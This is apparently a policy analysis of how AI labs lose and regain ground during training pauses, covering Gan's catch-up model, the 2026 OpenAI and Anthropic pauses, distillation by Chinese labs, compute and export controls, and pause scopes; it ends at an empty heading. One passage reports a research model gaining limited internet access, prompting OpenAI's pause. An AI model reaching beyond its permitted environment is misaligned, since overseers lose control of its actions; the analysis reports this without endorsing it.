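| Milestone planned for | Arrives if the lab repeats its old plan | Arrives if the lab keeps its usual research share | Share of the six months recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 10.4 | 26% |
| Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 15.3 | 46% |
| Month 18 | Month 24 | Month 20.4 | 60% |

The paused lab is six months late when the pause ends, but it makes up the time gradually. It reaches the milestone planned for month 18 only 2.4 months late. A comparison of capabilities soon after the pause will show a larger loss than one made a year later.

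The speed-up from better AI cancels out of this formula because a paused lab gets the help of better models later, but gets the same help once it reaches the same level. The result depends heavily on the square root, which Gan chose for illustration. If doubling research compute doubled research speed, the lab would recover 83% of the lost time by the last milestone in the table. With a fourth root, which gives a much weaker return, it would recover 38%.

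These percentages are uncertain for several reasons. Gan's scenario begins in the future, when AI has fully automated software engineering, and many of its numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan assumes that the lab follows the rules, and represents the rival only as a limit on how late the leader may be. Gan also assumes that compute arrives on schedule even if the pause reduces the lab's revenue. If compute only doubled during the year's wait, the lab would need a quarter of it, not an eighth, to match its original research compute. In the model, all capability research also stops, whereas a pause on large runs would let most experiments continue, so actual recovery could be higher.

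A forecaster could reasonably assume that a leader recovers 80% to 100% of the lost compute once it completes its first big run after the pause, and 40% to 80% of the lost capability within about a year. If the leader recovers 80% of the lost compute and both labs' compute grows fivefold a year, the lagging lab ends up within tenfold of the leader only if it started less than 12 times behind. On the last day of the pause, a lab that started up to 22 times behind would be within tenfold.

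### The pauses of 2026

The three real pauses so far were all much shorter than six months, and each stopped only some of the training at one lab.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was pausing some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, Axios reported. The pause included its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, while smaller training continued. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) seems to describe the same episode as a halt of "a few weeks" to OpenAI's biggest run, after the company found that its new model Astra was extremely good at hacking, so the length of the pause is a little uncertain. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, about three weeks after a two-week pause would have ended.

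The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Less capable models weren't covered. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, but that was a decision about releasing a finished model. This time a rival did release a model, Opus 5.5, two days after OpenAI stopped.

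Releasing Opus 5.5 two days into OpenAI's pause doesn't show that Anthropic was catching up. Two days is too short to train and test a model, so Anthropic almost certainly did nearly all the work before the pause began. The same is true of most releases during a short pause, because new models reflect decisions made months earlier. A rival might bring a release forward while the leader is distracted, which could win it customers but wouldn't make its model any better. If OpenAI's pause did help Anthropic, the effect would appear in later models and come mostly from OpenAI's delay.

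Anthropic's delay is more informative because the company has said more about what it is doing. It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of "at least six weeks". It also paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei, who heads the company, expects this to make up for some of the delay but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

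Some of the work done during the pause will be useful for the next run. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is improving its pretraining data and its reinforcement-learning exercises to make the model better aligned. It has also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. But it has moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, to safety and security projects, and is moving more than 100 others. If they stay there, Anthropic could lose more than six weeks' worth of capability research, a loss that formulas about chips leave out.

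Rivals have continued to release models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and Google says the last one ranks first on an index of coding agents. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Training for all these models started before anyone could have reacted to the delay.

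A newer model isn't necessarily better. In *AI #197*, thezvi calls GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model and finds it intelligent but less useful in many ways, and still mostly uses Opus 5.5.

Anthropic may not have lost a full six weeks. A reader replying to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining some models and be spending the time on their later training, as it would have done anyway, which would make the pause a natural gap between runs. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one, but that the company had already told prospective investors in October of a delay of "more than a month". A false statement to investors would carry legal risk, so the schedule probably did slip. It is still unclear whether Anthropic had the chips, data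 and staff ready to start in November.

Even an honest, complete halt of this length would be almost impossible to detect in estimates of training compute, because the best public estimates can be off by a factor of three. If compute grows fivefold a year, a six-week delay that a lab never recovered would leave its largest run about 17% smaller. OpenAI's eleven days in September, if never recovered, would leave its largest run 4 or 5% smaller.

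The two companies' pauses also partly offset each other. OpenAI's add up to about 25 days and Anthropic's to at least 42. If the different kinds of training counted equally and neither lab recovered any lost time, Anthropic would have lost about two and a half weeks relative to OpenAI.

One longer case involves a delayed release, not a paused training run. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A lab that holds back a finished model loses its lead in the market, but its researchers can keep learning from the model and training the next one. The episode shows that four months can matter commercially, but not that a lab which stops training for four months would lose the same amount of capability.

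### A delay of two or three days

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's modelling, Anthropic's delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If a six-week delay sets the lab back by two or three days, the lab would recover about 95% of the lost time.

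The figure comes from the group's simulation of how AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The group measures a policy's effect by how much later it makes a given level of capability arrive. Because the inputs are so uncertain, the group reports the median of a wide range of results. The important assumption behind the delay estimate is that research and development continue. Anthropic starts one pretraining run late, but its researchers keep working with the models they have, and pretraining is only one source of progress. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think even an outright limit on pretraining would slow progress less than other proposals.

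The group expects a larger effect from Anthropic's other commitment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the group's latest model and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. It makes sense that slowing the research itself matters more than delaying one run, though the comparison is a little unfair because the wait applies to every new model and the pretraining delay happens only once.

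In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposed a waiting period but decided against making labs wait before they train the next version of a model, partly because methods would pile up in the meantime and create an overhang. That worry is reasonable if the AI Futures Project is right about how much research continues without new pretraining.

The six-week estimate should not be scaled up in proportion to a six-month pause. Six months is a little over four times as long, which would give a delay of 9 to 13 days, but a lab can fill six weeks with further training of its existing models much more easily than six months. A pause on all large runs would also stop the biggest reinforcement-learning runs, which Anthropic's delay does not.

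The estimate also doesn't measure whether any lab overtakes another. It gives only the change in when dangerous capabilities arrive, and by then the paused lab has had time to recover. Suppose Anthropic was four weeks ahead of a rival and its next model came out six weeks late. The rival would have the best model for two weeks before Anthropic regained the lead, even if dangerous capabilities arrived only three days later than without the pause. If two labs were on course to reach those capabilities a day apart, a three-day delay would be enough to change which got there first.

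## How fast lagging labs advance while the leader waits

The calculations so far are based on lagging labs keeping their usual pace while the leader waits. How fast their training compute grows depends on money and chips, and the leader's pause doesn't give them more of either. How fast their models improve depends partly on the leader, because they copy its methods and train on its models' outputs. A pause gives them time to do more of this, but after a while they have little new to copy.

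### What lagging labs take from the leader

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three ways a lab could keep up with labs that have ten times its compute. The lab can invent better methods, copy the leader's, or train on the outputs of the leader's models. Any of these could improve the lab's models, but it gains on the leader only if the leader benefits less from the same step.

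Labs with more compute are probably better placed to invent new methods. They can run more experiments, and some methods save more compute in larger training runs. They also pay better. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

Lagging labs can advance by copying the leader's methods. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several labs built their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. But ideas and researchers move in both directions, and the leaders can copy DeepSeek's published methods. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day it came out would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader normally uses those months to move further ahead. The leader can't do that during a pause, so methods that leaked beforehand would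 help lagging labs more than they otherwise would.

Distillation, which trains one model on the answers of a stronger one, most clearly favours lagging labs, because the leader has no better model to learn from. American labs now spend more than half of their computing on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A lab that trains on the resulting models' answers skips much of the trial and error involved in those techniques. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

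Epoch AI guesses, from patchy evidence, that distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) can reduce the compute a lab needs several-fold across a broad range of skills, but probably not tenfold. The reduction for a single skill can be much larger, which makes individual tests misleading. A model's size also limits how much it can learn from distillation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on its outputs scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8%.

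Chinese labs have done this on a large scale. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that, according to Anthropic, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions with Claude. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months (Hindustan Times).

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, because a lab close behind the leader benefits in other ways too. For example, leading labs pay a premium for new datasets and reinforcement-learning exercises, which sellers often offer to everyone else for much less some months later.

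### How copying runs dry

Lagging labs can still learn from the leader during a pause on training, because its models stay on sale, its published methods stay public, and its staff can still change jobs. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. A lab with access to a model can therefore probably get most of the benefit of distillation within months.

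But copying can only bring a lab up to the level of the model it copies. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models partly for this reason. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, Zhang told staff that distillation could at best keep closing the gap and was unlikely to let them overtake those companies.

The model in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* describes this with one equation. The follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability each month, a, and copying closes a fixed share, δ, of whatever gap remains, G. Once the leader stops,

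gap closed per month = a + δG

Suppose the gap is 100 points when the leader stops, and the follower has been keeping pace six months behind. It must then be gaining 100 ÷ 6, or 16.7 points a month. If δ is 0.133, copying supplies 13.3 of those points and the follower's own research the other 3.4. The ratio of the two, u, is about 3.9. As the gap shrinks, copying brings in less and less:

| Months since the leader stopped | Gap left | Points a month from copying | Points a month from own research |
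|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

The middle rows come from solving the equation. With G₀ for the gap at the start, the gap after t months is

gap left = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

After six months, the gap is 125.5 × 0.451 − 25.5, or 31 of the original 100 points. Setting the gap to zero gives the catch-up formula introduced earlier (Gan's Proposition 1). With these values, the catch-up time is ln(4.9) ÷ 0.133, or about 12 months.

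To find u, Gan divides the catch-up time by the calendar lag. The result is (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u, which equals 2 when u is about 3.9. If the follower copied nothing, the ratio would be 1 and the follower would catch up in exactly six months. So if two labs are equally far behind and moving equally fast, the one that relies more on copying catches up more slowly.

These inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and the group put the lag at four to eight months. With a 12-month catch-up time and a four-month lag, copying would supply 94% of the follower's progress, and 20% of the gap would remain after six months. With an eight-month lag, copying would supply 58%, and 39% of the gap would remain.

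Gan also has a version of the model in which better AI speeds up research. In that version, a follower that is six months behind but has the same research capacity as the leader catches up in 4.4 months without copying anything. The leading American labs resemble this follower more than they resemble a Chinese lab short of chips.

The model includes only one leader for lagging labs to copy. If OpenAI alone paused, other labs could keep learning from new versions of Claude and Gemini. They would run out of advances to copy only if every lab near the front stopped.

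Holding back finished models would slow the followers more directly. If copying gains Chinese labs six months, and American labs keep each model to themselves for six months longer, the Chinese labs lose about six months of new models to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that the balance between American and Chinese labs might hardly change. Lagging labs would benefit more from a pause that stops training but leaves the best models on sale.

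### If the leader slows down

Gan's Proposition 2 covers a leader that slows down without stopping. If the leader advances at a steady v points a month, the gap moves towards

resting gap = (v − a) ÷ δ

A leader stays ahead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In the example, the leader must gain 3.4 points a month to do this, about a fifth of its former speed.

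If the leader slows to half speed, 8.3 points a month, its advantage falls from 100 points to 66 in six months and eventually settles at 37. The follower never catches up while the leader keeps that pace, but it would catch up sooner if the leader then stopped completely. A complete stop at the start would let the follower catch up in 12 months. After six months at half speed, catching up would take 9.6 months, and once the advantage has settled, it would take 6.8.

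In the version with accelerating research, the leader stays ahead indefinitely if it puts 0.86% of its compute into capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. If it puts in 0.5% and spends a quarter of its compute on safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The percentages are this small partly because Gan assumes that research speed rises only with the square root of compute. They are a poor guide to how far a real lab could safely cut back.

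### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The gap then seemed to shrink. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

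The latest estimates of the lag are back near the old average. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from December 2026, puts it at six and a half months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between the Chinese model GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and warns that the lag could grow to nine.

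*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, makes the strongest claim that followers are speeding up. It divides the history of language models into three eras, measures how long open models took to match the first important closed model of each, and concludes that this time halves with each era. In the era of reasoning models, open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer, they matched Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months and GPT-5.2 in six.

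Three eras, with one or two comparisons in each, are weak evidence for a trend. The authors also still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although the Chinese model Kimi K3 scores higher on their own set of tests. More importantly for a pause, the leaders kept releasing models throughout, so Moonshot could learn from newer models while it was catching up with Opus 4.5. The 4.8 months is the calendar time Moonshot took to catch up under those conditions, and it might have needed longer if Anthropic had stopped at Opus 4.5.

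Most published estimates of the lag are probably too low. *How far behind are open models?* found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, which are harder for labs to prepare for. The estimates also usually compare release dates, but American labs often keep finished models to themselves for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to the lag to account for this. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 was released 218 days after it finished training, which is longer than a six-month pause.

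American labs are much closer together. Amodei estimates they are only a few months apart, which is why he called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", Freedom Bunker reports. By Gan's formula, a rival three months behind catches up within six months even if four-fifths of its progress had come from copying. A leader that stopped improving its models for six months would probably lose its capability lead to another American lab before a Chinese lab got close.

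The measured lags can replace the AI Futures Project's judgements in the formula. The share of progress that comes from copying is harder to measure, but it can be roughly estimated from compute. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. A Chinese lab that keeps pace would then get about 53% of its progress from its own research and 47% from copying, a much smaller share from copying than Gan assumes.

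| Calendar lag | If copying supplies 80% | If copying supplies 47% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12% of the gap left after six months; level after 8 months | Level after 5.4 months |
| 7 months | 38% left; level after 14 months | 30% left; level after 9.5 months |
| 14 months | 64% left; level after 28 months | 61% left; level after 19 months |

How close a follower gets to the leader after six months depends far more on its initial lag than on how much it copies. If all the leading labs halted completely, Chinese labs, which lag by seven months on average, would still have roughly a third of the gap to close. The amount of copying matters more in longer pauses, where it changes when the follower catches up by several months.

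Another estimate, which doesn't use the AI Futures Project's figures, also supports a catch-up time of around a year for Chinese labs. According to ChinaTalk, the think tank IFP calculates that the American advantage in compute should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts that lead by about half. Without distillation, a lab 13 months behind would need about 13 months to reach the leaders' present level, so if the leaders stopped, it should catch up in about 13 months at most. This assumes that capability keeps rising with compute as it has in the past.

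### Who came within tenfold of GPT-4, and when

Copying lets a lab do more with its compute but doesn't give it more compute, so how quickly lagging labs can scale up their training runs is a separate question. The years since GPT-4 offer some evidence. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a lab came within a factor of ten of GPT-4's training compute with its first run of at least 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

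The table shows an early run by each lab that passed this mark. Most of the figures come from Epoch AI. The Qwen2.5 figure comes from multiplying six by the model's 72 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens.

| Lab | Model | Months after GPT-4 | Compute as a multiple of GPT-4's | Times behind the record at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Dec 2023) | 9 | 2.4 | Set the record |
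| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 15 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1-405B (July 2024) | 16 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-72B (Sept 2024) | 18 | 0.37 | 6.4 |
| ByteDance | Doubao-pro (Oct 2024) | 19 | 1.2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (Dec 2024) | 21 | 0.16 | 15 |
| xAI | Grok 3 (Feb 2025) | 23 | 17 to 22 | Set the record |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 28 | 0.14 | 167 |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5 (Aug 2025) | 29 | 0.21 | 114 |

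These are the latest possible dates, because several labs probably passed the mark earlier with smaller models. Google was already within range when GPT-4 came out. Its 2022 model PaLM had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens, which comes to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Z.ai may have passed the mark in August 2024 with GLM-4-Plus, if the estimate based on its test scores is roughly right.

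In September 2023, six months after GPT-4's release, only Google and perhaps Anthropic seem to have been within a factor of ten of its training compute. Most other labs took between one and two and a half years to get that close. But several of them were just starting in 2023, so their record may understate how fast an established lab with chips and trained staff can advance.

xAI shows how little a lab's past can reveal about its next run. Musk founded the company in 2023, the year he signed the letter calling for a pause. In February 2025 it released Grok 3, whose training compute Epoch AI has put at 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in one list and 4.6 × 10²⁶ in another. On either estimate, a company less than two years old had set the world record by a wide margin. No growth rate calculated from xAI's earlier models would have predicted this. Knowing that it was filling an enormous data centre with chips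 would have been much more useful.

The Chinese labs fell further behind. In October 2024, ByteDance was only a factor of two behind the record for training compute. Four months later it was 14 to 18 times behind, because Grok 3 had raised the record. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai reached GPT-4's range only after the record had moved far beyond it.

Their training runs also grew slowly. DeepSeek-V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.1 took 3.6 × 10²⁴ eight months later, according to Epoch AI. Alibaba went from 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP with Qwen2.5 to a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁵ with Qwen3-Max a year later, a factor of 1.9. At Alibaba's rate, a lab could get within a factor of 10 of a paused leader's compute in six months only if it started less than a factor of 14 behind, compared with 22 at the fivefold yearly growth assumed earlier.

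Growth may have picked up since. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). K3's training run was probably much larger than Kimi K2's, but the total parameter count doesn't show how many parameters K3 uses for each token.

### Chips and export controls

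The United States restricts sales of the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that this makes compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, which also spent around a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025. On these figures, Chinese companies would have bought less than a sixth as much compute as American ones.

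Estimates of the overall American advantage over China vary, partly because they count different things. IFP's 16-fold figure compares the two countries' leading labs, while Parrack puts the national advantage at about ninefold.

Chinese labs can get chips from domestic makers, through legal purchases, by smuggling, or by renting them abroad. Domestic production is small. The Decoder reports that an analysis cited by Anthropic puts Huawei's total computing capacity at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic campaigns for strict export controls, so it may have picked a low estimate. The Trump administration has been willing to sell China Nvidia's H200 chips, but Beijing has avoided them to develop its own industry, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

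The US Commerce Department has tightened its rules, making it harder for Chinese customers to rent computing capacity from data centres elsewhere in Asia, and the region now has more capacity than it can use, Tom's Hardware reports. Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases because it can't get enough advanced chips. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips, which should eventually make it less dependent on Nvidia.

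An American pause would not ease China's compute shortage. Epoch AI thinks the compute gap between the two countries is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. It is less certain about the longer run, when China may catch up in chipmaking.

American labs behind the leader face no export controls, and xAI's rise suggests that with enough money they can carry out a record-sized training run within two years. But it takes longer than six months to plan and build a data centre and fill it with chips. So the labs most likely to come within a factor of ten of the leader's training compute during a pause are those that had already ordered their chips when it began.

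Chip shortages also slow a lab's own research, but in Gan's model this lengthens catch-up time only modestly. Cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Halving the rate of copying lengthens it to 14.9 months.

American labs are trying to reduce copying. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, according to ChinaTalk. Copying as a whole has surely fallen by less, because methods still spread, Chinese labs keep the data they have already collected, and Anthropic itself expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards. Even if its reasoning is hidden, a model that works on a customer's code has to show its actions, and a rival can train on those.

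### Similar capability on a hundredth of the compute

Models trained with very different amounts of compute can get similar scores on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests into one score. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, scored 145.1 after about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Grok 4 scored 147.4 after about 5 × 10²⁶, according to Epoch AI. The margins of error overlap, so the two models may have been equally capable, although Grok 4 used 119 times as much compute.

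Comparing Kimi with Grok 4 makes Kimi look better than it should, because Epoch AI considers Grok 4 inefficient for its size. GPT-5 scored 150.0 using an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 16 times Kimi's figure, though that estimate is speculative. Even against GPT-5, Moonshot was only five points behind OpenAI in capability with less than a tenth of the compute.

Moonshot's training compute total excludes most of the work that made its model possible. OpenAI, Anthropic and others had already run the experiments that showed which methods work. If Moonshot trained on Claude's answers, as Anthropic alleges, it also benefited from Anthropic's reinforcement learning. A lab that copies well can make do with smaller training runs, so it may get closer to the leader in capability while falling further behind in compute.

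Once a lagging lab has nothing left to copy from the leader, its smaller supply of compute holds it back more. In Gan's simulation, a follower that overtakes a paused leader has to rely on its own research, so it advances at only 13% of the pace the leader would manage at full speed with the same capability on the same date. A leader that waits 36 months loses its lead in the simulation, but after restarting it still reaches AI that surpasses human scientists in every field before the follower does.

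## Who the pause binds and what outsiders gain

Only labs that can keep training can use a pause to catch up, so how much they gain depends on which labs must stop. The 2026 proposals range from one company pausing alone to a treaty between the United States and China. The table compares four scopes, assuming a six-month pause and full compliance by everyone it covers.

| Who stops | Who gains in compute | Who gains in capability |
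|---|---|---|
| One leading lab | Nobody gains on the record unless that lab holds it | Other leading American labs, on the paused lab |
| All leading American labs | Other American labs and, if they have the chips, Chinese labs, on all the leaders | Chinese labs and other American labs, on all the leaders |
| All American labs above a threshold | Smaller American labs, up to the threshold; Chinese labs, without that limit | Chinese labs, and American labs that need little compute |
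| American and Chinese labs above a threshold | Smaller labs in both countries, up to the threshold; labs elsewhere, without that limit | Labs that need little compute, and labs in other countries |

### One lab

If only one leading lab pauses, its nearest rivals gain the most. Suppose the top three labs are each two months apart and the first one stops for six months. If the others keep their usual pace, the second lab catches up after two months and the third after four. A Chinese lab that started seven months behind the first lab is only one month behind it when the pause ends.

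But that Chinese lab is still five months behind the second lab, which now has the best model. When only one lab pauses, followers get closer to the frontier only by the lead that lab had over its nearest rival, which in this case is two months.

A single lab's pause may not change how far other labs trail the largest training run in compute. For example, if Anthropic has never trained a model larger than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, it could pause for six months without changing that gap for any other lab.

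A lab that stops alone can't count on its rivals to wait. Freedom Bunker reports that Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement means using AI models to build the next generation of models. If it is speeding up research at rival labs, six months now would put a paused lab further behind than it would have a few years ago.

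This matters when judging the motives of companies that call for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Amodei, called for one in September. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, reports a similar suspicion from Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms expert. Ma thought that AI companies all want others to slow down "while they keep running", and predicted that none would slow down.

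Four days after the article appeared, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for eleven days, and Anthropic's delay followed in November. Ma's prediction was therefore wrong, though both pauses were far shorter than six months. A leading lab loses ground if it stops alone but keeps most of its lead if everyone stops, so it makes sense that company heads mostly ask for rules that also cover their rivals.

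### All the leading American labs

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what others did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei states that this "pacing" does not mean halting training. According to 24 Chasa's *Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект трябва да се забави*, companies may need government help with the second step because some forms of cooperation could conflict with competition law.

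Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal. If those three companies and Anthropic stopped for six months, Meta could be among the main beneficiaries. Its largest known run is about 19 times smaller than Astra's, and if its runs grew fivefold a year, they would be about nine times smaller when the pause ended. The estimate for Meta dates from April 2025, so its largest run may already be within tenfold of Astra's. Meta also faces no export controls, so it is better placed than any Chinese lab to gain in compute.

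Chinese labs would gain mainly in capability. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* treats compute and model intelligence as separate leads, and describes the democracies' compute lead as substantial. Given the lags and copying rates estimated earlier, a complete six-month halt by every leading American lab would probably erase about two-thirds of those labs' capability lead over the average Chinese follower.

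ChinaTalk also expects that limiting American labs' compute or methods would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. Each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a lab that gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than one might expect. Chinese labs would probably catch up first in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software by itself. ChinaTalk thinks they are closest to American labs there and have copied the most.

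President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. Qi reports that the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said a moratorium would make America lose its competitive edge over China. Amodei shares some of this concern. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Qian, quotes his warning that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". He would still give up some of that lead for safety, which Trump and Johnson don't want to do.

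Amodei puts the lead at six to twelve months at most, so by his estimate a six-month halt would use up half to all of it. That is probably too pessimistic, because a follower that relies on copying slows down as it approaches a leader that has stopped. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does, and that America has other ways to restrain China.

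Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. Without a number, any lead can seem too small to risk. Qian also finds that several supposed Chinese advantages matter little for a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to use the extra power for computing. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Neither electricity nor returning researchers would help a Chinese lab much within six months.

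Outsiders would also gain much less if the leading labs stopped only pretraining. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis projection that pretraining would account for 7% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, down from 67% in early 2024. The labs could still use the other 93%, including for reinforcement learning, and their models would keep improving.

### Every American lab above a threshold

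A law could cover labs that would never join a voluntary agreement. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. Common Dreams reports that it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. That pause has no fixed length, so foreign labs could keep gaining until those regulations were in place.

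If the law used a compute threshold, smaller American labs could grow until they reached it. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, they could reach at best about a tenth of Astra's compute. They could get much closer in capability, because most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less compute than the limit. For the same reason, the law might hardly slow Anthropic. It would mainly stop labs that depend on larger runs, and Anthropic could pull ahead of them without breaking it.

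Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects to Amodei's legislative plan because he thinks regulating frontier labs lets incumbents write the rules and shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker. A six-month pause on training runs above a threshold would instead favor newcomers at first, since it would stop the incumbents' large training runs and leave small companies free to grow. Le Pogam's worry applies more to permanent rules, which newcomers would have to satisfy once they became large.

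In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose a different kind of threshold, based on when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. The government would encourage any company that exceeded it to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They aren't sure that even this would do more good than harm. One of their criteria is that a policy should not systematically disadvantage the more cautious labs and countries. A pause by one lab fails this test, and so does an American pause that China ignores.

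Gan simulated several domestic rules with a foreign follower racing the leader. One of them requires a lab to do its research with an older model, much like the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei proposes. It lowers the risk of catastrophe from the leader's own AI from 75% to 68%, but raises the combined risk from both countries from 80% to 87%. The rule slows the leader most in the late stages, so the follower can catch up when the models are most dangerous. A 12-month halt at the start, with the leader's research effort shifted to safety, lowers the combined risk to 29%.

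These percentages depend on inputs Gan chose for illustration. They also assume that the first country to finish developing highly advanced AI ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the combined risk is 99% if both countries race, 97% with the older-model rule and 94% with the early halt. Still, the simulation suggests that an American restriction can do more harm if it slows the leader late than if it stops the leader early.

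### The United States and China together

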